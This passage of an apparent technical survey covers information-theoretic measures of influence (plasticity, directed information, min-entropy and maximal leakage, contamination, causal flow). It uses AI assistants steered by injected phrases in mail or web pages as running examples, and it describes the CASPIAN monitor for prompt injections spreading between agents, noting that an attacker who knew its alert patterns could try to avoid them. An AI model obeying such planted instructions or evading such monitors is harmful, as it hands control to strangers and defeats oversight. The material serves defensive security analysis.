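The answer changes if the assistant acts on the mail every day. Suppose Monday's message decides which of two suppliers gets every order for the rest of the year. The first order reveals the choice, so every later order can be predicted from the assistant's own past actions. Directed measures count an influence when it first appears in the assistant's actions and do not measure how long it lasts. The flow is therefore 1 bit over the whole year but zero over Friday alone, even though the message also determined Friday's order.

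Plasticity is the largest such flow over a set E of environments:

plasticity = max over e in E of I(O[a…b] → A[c…d])

If E contains only one environment, this measure is the influence that actually occurs there. If E contains more than one, it is the influence the agent would allow in the environment that affects it most, so adding environments to E can never lower the measure.

Plasticity is positive exactly when, at some step, knowing the observations reduces uncertainty about the action. Abel and colleagues list agents with zero plasticity: those that follow a fixed script, those that always draw their action from the same distribution, and those whose actions depend only on how many steps have passed or on their own earlier actions. Internal randomness therefore adds no plasticity. A fully deterministic agent can have plenty, for instance if it takes one action whenever it sees a certain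 symbol and another otherwise.

### One number with two names

In this framework an agent is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each next action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each next observation. Swapping the names turns each into the other, and it follows that

plasticity of the agent = empowerment of the environment

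and the other way round. The proof only substitutes one definition into the other, so the identity is as good as the definitions. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with poker. Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her influence over his play and his susceptibility to hers are the same quantity. More chips give her more possible bets, which raises both.

If an assistant reads the web, its developer can't make it responsive to a web page without also giving the page's author power over it, because the identity makes these two quantities equal. But the identity applies to one agent and one environment at a time, so an assistant can respond strongly to its user's instructions and hardly at all to a stranger's, if it can tell them apart.

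Abel and colleagues also bound the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity. By the conservation law, the two flows over the same pair of windows add up to a mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. With k observations from an alphabet of size |O| and l actions from an alphabet of size |A|,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min( k log₂ |O| , l log₂ |A| )

(The paper gives the numbers of steps as b−a and d−c, but each is one too few because the windows include both ends. For a one-step window, the printed bound would be zero.) Over ten steps, an agent with two actions and four possible observations has at most 10 bits to divide between information flowing in and information flowing out. If 7 bits flow in, at most 3 can flow out.

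A corridor of n+1 rooms illustrates the trade-off. Each room has a light and a lever, and a mouse sees only the light in the room it occupies. In room i, pulling the lever changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip determines the light. At the left end, the lever does nothing, so every change of the light gives the mouse new information. At the right end, the mouse controls the light and learns nothing new from it. Rooms in between mix the two. A mouse that sits in the left room and ignores the light has no plasticity, even though information is available to it.

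How much this tension matters depends on how close the combined flows are to the channel's capacity. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey at most 16.6 bits per token, or 16,600 bits in a 1,000-token exchange. If the flows in both directions total a few hundred bits, either could grow many times over without reducing the other. The tension also applies only within a single pair of windows, so an agent can absorb information at one time and exert control at another.

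### Environments that leave nothing to chance

Under these definitions, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. The environment's replies follow from the agent's actions by a fixed rule, so the past actions determine the past observations. The observations then add nothing to the prediction of the next action, and every term in the sum is zero. An agent that reads a fixed instruction manual and obeys each line therefore has zero plasticity, as does an agent that never opens it.

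Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may look puzzling and offer two replies. The first is that a deterministic environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the agent has no alternatives to react to. The second is that plasticity could be positive if it were defined on the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that can remember only its last five observations has forgotten some of them by the seventh step, so the environment can look random to it.

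The first reply is reasonable for a single environment, but it doesn't cover a choice among several. Suppose one website always shows "buy", another always shows "sell", and an agent obeys whichever it reads. Each site is deterministic, so the plasticity is zero for each, and the maximum over the pair is also zero. Add a third site that flips a coin once and then behaves like one of the other two, and the maximum becomes 1 bit. Channel capacity avoids this problem because its maximum already covers every such mixture. Anyone who uses plasticity to measure exposure to attack should therefore add the mixtures to E, unless E is the set of all possible environments, which already contains them.

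### An agent that maximises its plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how an agent would behave if plasticity were its only goal. They used Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Bellman equation for such a model gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. With s and a the last state and action, s′ the new state and a′ the action the agent then takes, theirs is

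V(s,a) = max over π of E[ log₂ ( π(a′|s,a,s′) / q(a′|s,a) ) + γ V(s′,a′) ]

Here π is the policy, γ is a discount factor below 1, and q is the policy averaged over the states that might have followed. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the new state and the next action, given the previous state and action. The agent earns reward when its action reveals which state it landed in.

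Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a single solution and that some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. The average q links the choices for all possible new states, so the agent can't find that policy by picking the best action for each state separately, and checking every combination soon becomes infeasible. Lucas and Precup prune the search with a method borrowed from packing problems.

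Their smallest test has two states and two actions. In one state the action fully determines what comes next, and in the other it gives the agent little control. The method settled on a policy that always takes one action in the first state and the other action in the second, with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. This is the deterministic-environment problem in reverse. The state fixes the action, so knowing the action doesn't help predict what follows, even though a different action could have changed the outcome. In Capdepuy's terms, the actual flow is zero but the potential flow is positive.

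The figure of 0.92 bits looks too high for directed information per step. The policy always leaves the controllable state for the other one, so an observer who has just seen the leaving action already knows the next action. This limits the rate to about 0.69 bits per step, whatever the odds in the uncontrollable state. An action that takes one of two values a third of the time has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so the published figure may have been calculated without conditioning on past actions. Lucas and Precup do report that their equation disagrees with the definition by Abel and colleagues, since policies with equal value under the equation differed in total plasticity.

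In another test, a car moves among five lanes while a random wind pushes it left, right or not at all. Trying to steer off the road had the lowest value, because the wind can push the car to fewer places when it is at the edge.

The last test is a grid of 35 squares with two rooms and a river. In one room the agent moves wherever it chooses. In the other, every action sends it to a random square of that room, so its choices don't affect where it goes next and there is nothing to learn. The agent still crosses the bridge to the random room. Each random move there gives it new information, and by basing its next action on the square it landed on, the agent can pass on up to 2 bits of that information per step.

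If plasticity is supposed to mean a capacity to learn, this result counts against the definition. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, adopts the same measure but warns that a high value may reflect reaction rather than learning. He proposes reporting it together with a sign of learning, such as how much the agent's parameters changed. The reward he proposes is improvement in prediction, which pure noise can't provide for long.

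Plasticity should count noise when it is used to measure outside influence. If an assistant's actions depend on random characters on a web page, anyone who can edit the page can steer the assistant. Random input is also a good way to reveal this dependence, because it triggers every response the system has. For instance, the mail assistant reached its capacity when a random half of the messages contained the phrase. Plasticity is a bad guide only when someone builds an agent to seek it.

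### Messages between agents

Several groups in 2026 have tried to measure directed influence in conversations and in teams of agents, where each one's output is another's input. They all measure how much better a model predicts the receiver's next move from the sender's messages and the receiver's own past than from that past alone, and they use this gain in place of the exact directed information.

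*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model as the predictor. The model scores the words of a speaker's next turn twice, once with the whole conversation and once with a mask that stops those words from drawing directly on the other speaker's turns. The average difference, in bits per token, is the semantic transfer entropy. In synthetic conversations between speakers with flexible or rigid styles of thinking, flexible speakers had slightly more influence than rigid ones, at 0.52 bits against 0.46.

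A much larger gap appeared in 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. The flow from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction, and the persuader had the larger flow in 98% of the conversations. Several standard persuasion tactics, especially personal stories, were associated with lower values. Goodall and colleagues suggest that a story is self-contained and so does little to predict the listener's reply. The directed information measures how much one person's words help predict another's, and a persuader can win a donation without making the listener's wording more predictable.

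Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, studied a simulated four-limbed walker, with no language model involved. In one design each limb's controller received a sensor reading of its own force, and in the other it received readings from the other limbs. Dubnov trained one predictor of a limb's next command with these messages and one without, and took the difference in bits per action:

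| Condition | Own readings | Other limbs' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.295 ± 0.060 | 0.341 ± 0.161 |
| Compound failure (a peripheral fault plus weaker central control) | 0.203 ± 0.156 | 2.276 ± 2.321 |

The large value in the failure condition fits the walker's behaviour. When the walker lost a limb and its central control signal dropped out, it strayed less from its path if it had readings from other limbs (an average error of 1.61, against 2.40 without them). But the spread across training runs of the predictor is as large as the average, so a few extreme runs could easily account for the 2.276. Dubnov also states that the measure isn't exact directed information.

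His more useful finding is that the messages' stable advantage in predicting the limb's next command disappeared when he tried to predict the walker's later path error instead. The walker's own mechanics and the other limbs can hide a message's effect on the path. A researcher who looks only at final outcomes could therefore conclude that a message had no influence when it had changed an action.

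*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), the most practical attempt, monitors groups of language-model agents for attacks that spread. A single planted instruction can corrupt a shared memory, alter tool results and pass from agent to agent while each message looks harmless. After each turn, *CASPIAN* estimates a conditional transfer entropy between every pair of agents, separately for messages, shared memory, tool results and execution behaviour. To keep this fast, it compresses each agent's activity into a short list of numbers and its history into a running average.

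The estimates form a matrix with one row and one column per agent. The program uses this matrix to compute the strengths of the two strongest patterns by which influence spreads. It starts an alert when total influence grows while the gap between these strengths narrows. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, ordinary collaboration can temporarily raise total influence without narrowing the gap.

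They tested the program on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks for building agent teams. This gave 2,908 recorded runs, mostly with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. In AutoGen, one of the frameworks, the program had a 94% chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless run. The best rival detector reached 82%, and a language model that read the whole record reached 81%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless runs, the program caught 87% of attacks and detected 79% within five turns of the planted instruction. It also names the agent where the attack entered, and was right 86% of the time in its best setting.

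These results support using the program as an alarm, but they don't show that its estimates are correct in bits. The alert depends mainly on ratios and changes from turn to turn, so estimates that were all ten times too high could produce nearly the same alerts. Venkatesh and colleagues use "causal" only to mean that one agent's activity helps predict another's. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, fewer than 2% of alerts would be real. The detection rates apply only to the attacks in two benchmarks, and an attacker who knew which patterns trigger the alert could try to spread an instruction without producing them.

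## Worst-case capacity: how computer security measures influence

Computer-security researchers assume that an adversary chooses the inputs, so they care little about how often an input occurs in ordinary use. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows why. A malformed request could make an affected server return up to about 64 KiB of its memory, or some 524,000 bits. If one request in a million were malformed this way and the memory held unpredictable data, the average leak would be about half a bit per request. An attacker who sent only these malformed requests could still get about 524,000 bits from each one.

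Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025), in *NIFuzz*, give a program small enough to work out both figures. It takes a public number, which anyone can supply, and a secret one. If the public number is a multiple of 4, the program returns the secret's remainder on division by 4. Otherwise it returns the public number's own remainder. With uniformly random inputs, a quarter of the runs reveal 2 bits and the rest reveal nothing, so the average is 0.5 bits. An attacker simply sends 0 every time and gets 2 bits. (These figures are for an observer who knows the public number. Blackwell and colleagues put the average for one who doesn't at about 0.0013 bits, but with uniform inputs it works out at about 0.2.)

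### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer set the strictest possible standard, noninterference. A program meets it if any two runs with the same public inputs give the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. A program that publicly outputs the sum of a public number and a secret one fails, because when the public number is 0, the output is 0 if the secret is 0 and 1 if the secret is 1. The same definition covers influence if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Changing the untrusted inputs while the trusted inputs stay the same must then leave the trusted outputs unchanged.

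Noninterference corresponds to zero bits of influence. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010) prove in *Quantitative Information Flow* that a deterministic program satisfies noninterference exactly when the mutual information between the secret input and the output, given the public input, is zero for every distribution of inputs.

Few useful programs satisfy noninterference. An election system has to publish a total that depends on the secret votes, and a login page has to reject wrong passwords, which reveals that those guesses were wrong. The same problem arises with influence, since an assistant that summarises web pages can't produce the same summary for every page. Noninterference also doesn't distinguish small failures from large ones. A login page that reveals only whether one guess was right fails it, and so does a page that prints the password. Researchers in quantitative information flow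 wanted to distinguish between such programs and to accept small flows where a program needs them.

### A secret that escapes one time in eight

By 2009, most of these researchers measured a leak by the mutual information between the secret and the output. That year, Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that a measure of leakage is useful only if it puts a bound on what an adversary can do, and that mutual information fails this test when the adversary wants to guess the secret in one try.

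His argument uses two short programs. The secret is a uniformly random 8k-bit number, where k is at least 2. The first program prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second prints the last k + 1 bits of the secret.

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information is just the entropy of the output. In the first program the output is 1 with probability 7/8, and each of the 2^(8k−3) multiples of 8 has probability 2^(−8k). The leak is therefore

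(7/8) log₂ (8/7) + 2^(8k−3) × 2^(−8k) × 8k ≈ 0.169 + k bits

The second program leaks k + 1 bits, so by this measure it is slightly worse. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 7k − 1 bits unknown, so a guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^(7k−1). For a 64-bit secret, that is 1 in 2^55, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion.

Counting guesses doesn't fix the measure, because the average can be very high even when the first guess often succeeds. After seeing the first program's output, an adversary who keeps trying values for a 64-bit secret needs about 7 quintillion guesses on average, yet the first guess is right one time in eight. The average is so high because the other seven cases in eight, where the output doesn't reveal the secret, dominate it.

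Fano's inequality, the standard way to turn remaining entropy into a minimum chance of error, can greatly understate that chance. For a program that reveals the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number, it guarantees only that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, but a guess actually succeeds only once in 134 million tries. The inequality can't be tightened much in general, because for the first program with a 64-bit secret, it guarantees a failure rate of at least 86% and the true rate is 87.5%.

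### Measuring the adversary's gain directly

Smith's alternative starts from the adversary's chance of success. Before seeing any output, the best single guess is the most probable secret, so the chance is max p(x). After seeing output y the adversary picks the secret that is then most probable, and the average chance becomes

V(X|Y) = Σ max over x of p(x) p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all outputs y. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance has grown:

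min-entropy leakage = log₂ [ V(X|Y) / max p(x) ]

If the program is deterministic and each of n secrets is equally likely, every possible output adds 1/n to V(X|Y). With M possible outputs the chance rises from 1/n to M/n, so the leakage is log₂ M. The figures for a 64-bit secret are:

| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
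| Prints the secret if it is divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 8.17 | 61 | 1 in 8 |
| Prints the last 9 bits | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2^55 |
| Prints all but the last 3 bits | 61 | 61 | 1 in 8 |

Smith also wrote the third program, which he uses to challenge his own measure. Its min-entropy leakage is almost exactly the same as the first program's, but it poses a different threat. It never reveals the whole secret and always narrows it to eight values, so an adversary with several guesses would rather attack it than the first. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be more dangerous, because the adversary can tell when the output is the secret and can refrain from guessing when it isn't. Smith doubted that a single number could cover such a range of threats, but thought that one-guess success was basic enough to serve as a foundation. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* starts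 from his conclusion that measures based on Shannon entropy don't suit one-guess attacks, while *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* still treats the choice between Shannon entropy and min-entropy as a long-standing debate.

In 2012 Mário Alvim, Kostas Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Smith made the threat an explicit part of the measure. The analyst specifies a gain function g(w, x), the adversary's reward for taking action w when the secret is x. Leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the adversary's best expected reward. Min-entropy leakage is the special case where the action is a guess that earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the adversary may instead name three values and earns 1 if the secret is among them, it succeeds three times in eight against the third program, which leaks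 61 bits. Against the first program it still succeeds only one time in eight, and the leakage falls to 59.4 bits.

The analyst may not know what the adversary is after. Ibrahim Issa, Aaron Wagner and Sudeep Kamath dealt with this case in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2020). They let the adversary try to guess any function of the secret, even a randomised one, and take the function for which the output helps most. The result, maximal leakage, has a simple formula:

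maximal leakage = log₂ K, where K = Σ max over x of p(y|x)

The sum again runs over all outputs. Each term is the highest probability that any possible input gives that output. How often an input occurs makes no difference, as long as it can occur.

Maximal leakage is an upper limit on all the other measures. For a gain function that is never negative, the proof takes one line. Replacing each p(y|x) by its largest value over x can only increase the expected reward:

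Σ max over w of Σ p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x) ≤ K × max over w of Σ p(x) g(w,x)

The left side is the best expected reward with the output, and the right side is K times the best expected reward without it. The output can therefore raise any such reward by at most a factor of K. For one-guess attacks, the increase reaches this limit when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

Shannon's capacity obeys the same limit. Mutual information is the average divergence of p(y|x) from the overall output distribution, and measuring from any other baseline can only make the average larger, as happened with the museum question. Let the baseline give each output y the probability max p(y|x) / K. Then p(y|x) is never more than K times the baseline, so no divergence exceeds log₂ K. The measures therefore stand in this order:

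mutual information ≤ capacity ≤ maximal leakage

min-entropy leakage ≤ maximal leakage

leakage under any non-negative gain function ≤ maximal leakage

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage don't bound each other. Smith's first program has far more min-entropy leakage than mutual information. The opposite happens when a secret bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and a program prints the bit, flipped with probability 0.2. The output carries about 0.105 bits of mutual information with the secret, but the min-entropy leakage is zero because the best guess is 0 whatever the program prints.

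In a deterministic program, every reachable output has some input that produces it with certainty, so K is the number of reachable outputs, M, and maximal leakage and capacity are both log₂ M. Smith had noticed that his measure, with uniform secrets, equals capacity for deterministic programs, but he suspected that this was a coincidence because the match fails once programs use randomness. For example, when the mail assistant obeys its phrase nine times in ten, K is 0.9 + 1, which gives a maximal leakage of 0.93 bits, while the capacity is 0.76 bits.

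### From secrecy to control

The discussion so far concerns secrets leaking out. For an AI system that reads strangers' messages, it often matters more what gets in and how much it controls. Security researchers call this problem integrity. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba observed that integrity mirrors secrecy, with untrusted inputs in place of secret ones and trusted outputs in place of public ones.

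In 2010 Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, used this mirror to define contamination, the information that a trusted output carries about the untrusted input, for someone who knows the trusted input:

contamination = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input)

This measure of contamination is the usual formula for a leak with the labels changed. The assistant that forwarded a file only when a web page's bit matched its user's private setting had 1 bit of contamination.

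Contamination doesn't measure damage to the answer, so Clarkson and Schneider added a second quantity, suppression. It is the information about the correct output that the actual output fails to convey, and it has no useful counterpart for secrecy. Three programs that should simply repeat a trusted bit separate the two:

| What the program returns | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted bit and the untrusted bit, side by side | Yes | No |
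| The trusted bit, flipped at random by the program | No | Yes |
| The trusted bit, flipped whenever the untrusted bit is 1 | Yes | Yes |

An assistant that quotes a stranger's message next to a correct answer is like the first program. If the message makes the assistant leave a warning out of a summary, the assistant is more like the third program.

Programming mistakes can also suppress information. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that should add up ten random bits. A version that skips the first bit suppresses 1 bit of information about the correct sum. A version that reads one place too far, and so adds a random bit supplied by an attacker, suppresses about 0.93 bits. The loss is less than 1 bit partly because a total of 0 or 11 still reveals the correct sum. To separate the attacker's contribution from the program's, Clarkson and Schneider take the largest suppression that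 any distribution of untrusted inputs can cause and subtract the smallest. The difference is zero for the program that flips bits at random and 1 bit for the one that flips them on the attacker's command.

Contamination and suppression are both averages over a distribution. Contamination is therefore zero if the attacker in the third program always supplies 1, as with the mail assistant that found its phrase in every message, even though every output is wrong. Suppression is also zero because anyone who knows about the flip can undo it, but a user who doesn't know reads every bit wrongly. Clarkson and Schneider offer a version of their measures for users with mistaken beliefs about the inputs. They also propose maximizing contamination over all distributions. This should give the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate a user, but they left the proof to later work.

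Maximal leakage can be interpreted as a measure of control over a system's behaviour, without reference to an observer or a code. Suppose a system has M possible behaviours, and an attacker draws one of them at random as a target. If the system ignores its input, the target occurs with probability 1/M. If the attacker can choose the best input for each target, the probability rises to K/M, where K is the sum, over all behaviours, of the highest probability that any input gives each one. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of K, the factor by which the probability rises. With the assistant that obeys its phrase nine times in ten, an attacker who draws "forward" or "archive" at random gets the target 95% of the time, against 50% for an assistant that ignores its mail.

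### Telling an attack from ordinary use

The capacity of a deterministic program is log₂ M, where M is the number of outputs it can produce. The output's entropy is at most log₂ M, and an attacker reaches this maximum by choosing one input for each output and using those inputs equally often. If the program also has trusted inputs, M is instead the largest number of outputs that the untrusted input can produce for any fixed setting of the trusted inputs.

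James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song used this count in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009). They started from taint analysis, which follows data from the network through a running program and raises an alarm if the data affects a value it shouldn't, such as the address of the next instruction. This catches attackers who take over a program by overwriting that address, but it also raises false alarms, because legitimate programs often use the contents of a message to choose which code to run next.

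A yes-or-no test can't distinguish the two cases, but counting the addresses the sender can choose does. A message that selects one of eight routines gives its sender 3 bits of control over the next address, while an attacker who can write any 32-bit address there has 32 bits. Newsome and colleagues measured influence this way on ordinary compiled programs, including the servers that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked. Their measure correctly separated real attacks from false alarms, which a human analyst would otherwise have to do.

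The method works because hijacking usually gives an attacker far more choices than the programmer intended. It would miss an attack that needs only one of the eight routines, such as one that switches off the password check. It also depends on counting only the next address, because otherwise an uncompromised server that repeats part of a request would seem to be under its visitors' control.

### Computing the bound

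Counting outputs by running a program on every input is feasible only for the smallest programs. An analyst can instead translate the program into a logical formula that links its input bits to its output bits. A solver then looks for an output that satisfies the formula, the analyst excludes that output, and the solver looks for another. Finding nine different outputs proves that the capacity exceeds 3 bits. If the solver shows that no ninth output exists, the capacity is at most 3 bits. For larger numbers of outputs, model counters compute or estimate how many solutions a formula has without listing them. Newsome and colleagues used both kinds of tool and obtained either exact values or narrow ranges that hold with high probability.

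These methods are precise but hard to apply to large programs. Blackwell and colleagues describe a 2010 tool that handled fragments of six real programs and proved lower bounds of up to 7 bits. A 2016 method that combined exact analysis with statistics was tested on programs of 10 to 33 lines.

Blackwell and colleagues' own program, NIFuzz, is a fuzzer, which runs software repeatedly on partly random inputs and observes the outputs. If two runs with the same public input give different public outputs, a secret must have caused the difference. The number of distinct outputs then gives a lower limit on the capacity. NIFuzz also reports whether the leaked data came from a declared secret or from leftover memory, which helps programmers find the fault. In tests on 14 programs of up to 278,000 lines, eight of which had publicly catalogued security flaws, it found every known leak.

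Fuzzing scales well because it never examines the whole program, but this also limits what it can prove. A lower limit can show that a leak exists but not that a program is safe, since the next input might produce a new output. Direct counting is also impractical for large leaks. A billion distinct outputs establish only about 30 bits, and some leaks in the test set exceeded 500,000 bits, so NIFuzz has to estimate these. To calculate averages, Blackwell and colleagues also assume that all inputs are equally likely, because they don't know the real distribution.

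Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, so better tools will not remove it. Two runs are enough to show that a program violates noninterference. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, study how hard it is to check whether a program's flow is at most q bits. Refuting such a bound on capacity takes more than 2^q runs with different outputs, which means at least nine for 3 bits and over a million for 20. For programs without loops whose variables are all true or false, checking noninterference is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a counterexample is easy to verify but may be very hard to find. For the same programs, checking a bound of q bits is PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments make a formula true. Most computer scientists believe this is harder than checking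 noninterference.

The worst-case measures have one practical advantage. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) shows that, for a bound q fixed in advance, checking min-entropy leakage with uniform secrets is no harder than checking noninterference for the same simple programs. Each new output raises the number of distinct outputs found, so a fixed number of runs is enough to prove a violation. Mutual information lacks this property. Even if a thousand runs gave a thousand different outputs, it could still be close to zero, because all the untried inputs might lead to the same output.

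Developers can also compare the leakage of two programs without computing a number for either. Yasuoka and Terauchi showed in 2010 that deciding which of two programs leaks more is very hard in general. But deciding whether one program leaks at most as much as a second under every distribution is again only as hard as noninterference. It is enough to check that any two secrets that produce different outputs in the first program also do so in the second. A developer can therefore write a simple reference program, such as one that reveals only whether a password guess was right, and check that the real login page never reveals more.

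### The charge of pessimism

Capacity is the mutual information under the most damaging distribution of inputs, and critics object that this distribution may never occur in practice. The objection is strongest for secrets, because the adversary doesn't choose them. A login page that tests one guess has a capacity of 1 bit, which it reaches only if half of all passwords equal that guess. For a random 64-bit password, the mutual information is practically zero.

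A worst-case guarantee holds even if the analyst is wrong about the distribution. A maximal leakage of 1 bit means that seeing the output at most doubles the chance of guessing a password. If that chance was 1 in 2^64, it is now at most 1 in 2^63. If it was 1%, because 1% of people use the most common password, it is now at most 2%. The analyst needs some idea of the starting chance to judge the danger, but the factor of two holds in either case. Much of the objection to worst-case figures doesn't apply when the question is control rather than secrecy, because the attacker chooses the input.

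A worst-case measure can still be too pessimistic. Boris Köpf and David Basin considered a measure that is based only on the most revealing output a program can give. For the login page, that output is "correct", after which the adversary knows the password for certain. Smith points out that the measure therefore rates a login page as badly as a program that prints the password. Capacity and maximal leakage avoid this because they count all outputs together.

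Adding up the capacities of separate steps is a more damaging form of pessimism. A test of whether the secret equals a given number has a capacity of 1 bit, and so does a test of whether it is at most that number. Twenty tests of the second kind can single out one value among a million, so the sum of 20 bits is right for them. It is far too high for twenty tests of the first kind, which have only 21 possible results, or 4.4 bits, because either one of the guesses is correct or none is. Clarkson and Schneider meet the same problem with contamination, where a user who reads the lowest bit of an untrusted number and then the lowest two has learned 2 bits, not 3. They update the distribution after each run so that nothing is counted twice. For a worst-case bound, analysts treat the whole series as a single channel and count its possible results, which takes more work.

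Capacity also doesn't account for the computation an attacker needs. Suppose a program derives an address from a message with a cryptographic hash, a function whose 256-bit output nobody knows how to control except by trial and error. Nearly every output is reachable in principle, so the capacity is about 256 bits. But an attacker who can try only 2^40 messages can choose among at most 2^40 outputs, which is at most 40 bits of influence. Smith's measure also leaves out computational limits. He made this choice deliberately, and described combining information theory with limits on an adversary's computing power as a valuable but challenging task for later work.

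## Intervention: when statistical dependence is not causal influence

Every measure so far starts from a channel, the probability of each output for each input. A security researcher can find these probabilities by reading the program or by choosing its inputs. An auditor with only logs of ordinary use can count how often each output followed each input, but those counts can mislead because the same cause may have produced both the input and the output. Researchers who study causation therefore define influence as how the output changes when someone deliberately sets the input.

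### A reminder that the assistant never reads

Suppose an assistant pays a supplier's invoices from a calendar and never opens the supplier's reminders. An invoice is due on half of all days. On those days the supplier sends a reminder with probability 0.9, and the assistant pays with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. Given the kind of day, the two events are independent, so

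p(reminder and payment) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

The chance of neither a reminder nor a payment is also 0.41, so on 82% of days either both occur or neither does. Each occurs on half of all days, so their mutual information is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits per day. But if the supplier decided whether to send a reminder by flipping a coin, the assistant would pay with probability 0.5 whether or not one arrived. The reminders therefore have zero influence on the payments, and the two are correlated because the due date is a common cause of both.

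An auditor who knows the due dates can correct for them, because the conditional mutual information given the kind of day is zero. But *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) points out that conditioning can also hide real influence. Suppose the supplier sends a reminder on exactly the days when an invoice is due, and the assistant pays only because of the reminder. Once the auditor knows the kind of day, the reminder adds no information, so the conditional mutual information is again zero.

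### Two bits that matter only together

Suppose an assistant reads a fair bit X on a web page and an independent fair bit Z in an email, and approves a request exactly when they differ. Its output Y is then the exclusive-or of X and Z, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

Changing the web page X while keeping the email Z fixed always reverses the decision Y, even though I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) are both 0 bits. I(X,Z;Y) and I(X;Y|Z) are both 1 bit. All four values are the same as for the assistant that forwarded a file only when a web page's bit matched its user's private setting.

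An experimenter can miss this influence too. If they set the web page's bit while the emails keep varying, the approval rate stays at 50%. They have to hold the email fixed to find it.

Which figure matters depends on what an attacker knows. An attacker who can edit the page but can't see the email can reverse the decision but can't choose what it will be, while one who also knows the email's bit can choose it every time.

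### Mutual information in an experiment

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation p(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets the input to x. In the invoice example, p(payment|reminder) is 0.82 but p(payment|do(reminder)) is 0.5.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, used these probabilities to define information flow:

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

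The first sum runs over all x and y, and the sum in the denominator over all x′. This is the mutual information between X and Y when an experimenter draws x with its usual frequency and sets the input to x. It is 0 bits for both the reminder and the exclusive-or. If the experimenter also sets the other input to the exclusive-or, the measure is written I(X → Y | do(Z)) and equals 1 bit. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that measuring a direct flow requires setting every other source, or at least enough of them to block the indirect routes.

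Ay and Polani also found a case where transfer entropy, which measures how much one sequence's past improves the prediction of another, misses strong influence. In their example, two systems copy each other at every step. Each system's own past determines its next value, so the other's past adds nothing to the prediction and the transfer entropy is zero. Janzing and colleagues call this example somewhat unfair, since no amount of observation could distinguish it from two systems that ignore each other, so they let each copy go wrong with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.01, the transfer entropy is about 0.06 bits per step, while an experimenter who set one system's value would find 0.92 bits of influence on the other. As ε shrinks, the transfer entropy tends to zero and the influence tends to 1 bit.

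Tsur and colleagues show that when two sequences influence each other, the average gap between observing one and setting it equals the directed information from the other sequence back to it. For an assistant's incoming messages, this gap is the directed information from the assistant's earlier actions to those messages. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) concludes that if this return flow is small, an analyst can identify causal effects from logs, without an experiment. The result requires a model that includes the common causes. In the invoice example, nothing flows from payments back to reminders, but logs that omit the due dates still give 0.32 bits of false influence.

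Even with an experiment, researchers must choose how much weight to give each input. Janzing and colleagues prefer to weight inputs by their ordinary frequencies rather than use the capacity, because rare inputs are hard to study from sparse data. Ay and Polani's measure also uses ordinary frequencies, so it is still zero for the agent that obeys a fixed instruction manual.

### Cutting an arrow

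Researchers who study causation draw a system as a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Janzing and colleagues wanted to measure the strength of each arrow, and they found that information flow fails to do this in some diagrams.

Suppose a program stores a fair bit, makes a copy, and sounds an alarm if the two differ. The copying never fails, so the alarm never sounds. Because the output is constant, every form of mutual information with it is zero. Setting only the copy gives a flow of zero, for the same reason as with the web page and the email. Holding the original fixed still gives zero, because the copy then always has the same value. But the connection from the copy to the alarm matters, since without it the alarm couldn't stay silent for both values of the original.

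Their solution is to cut the arrow rather than set the variable. They disconnect X from Y and feed Y an independent value x′, drawn with the usual frequencies of X. The causal strength is the divergence of the original distribution from the one after the cut. If Y's only other direct cause is Z, this is

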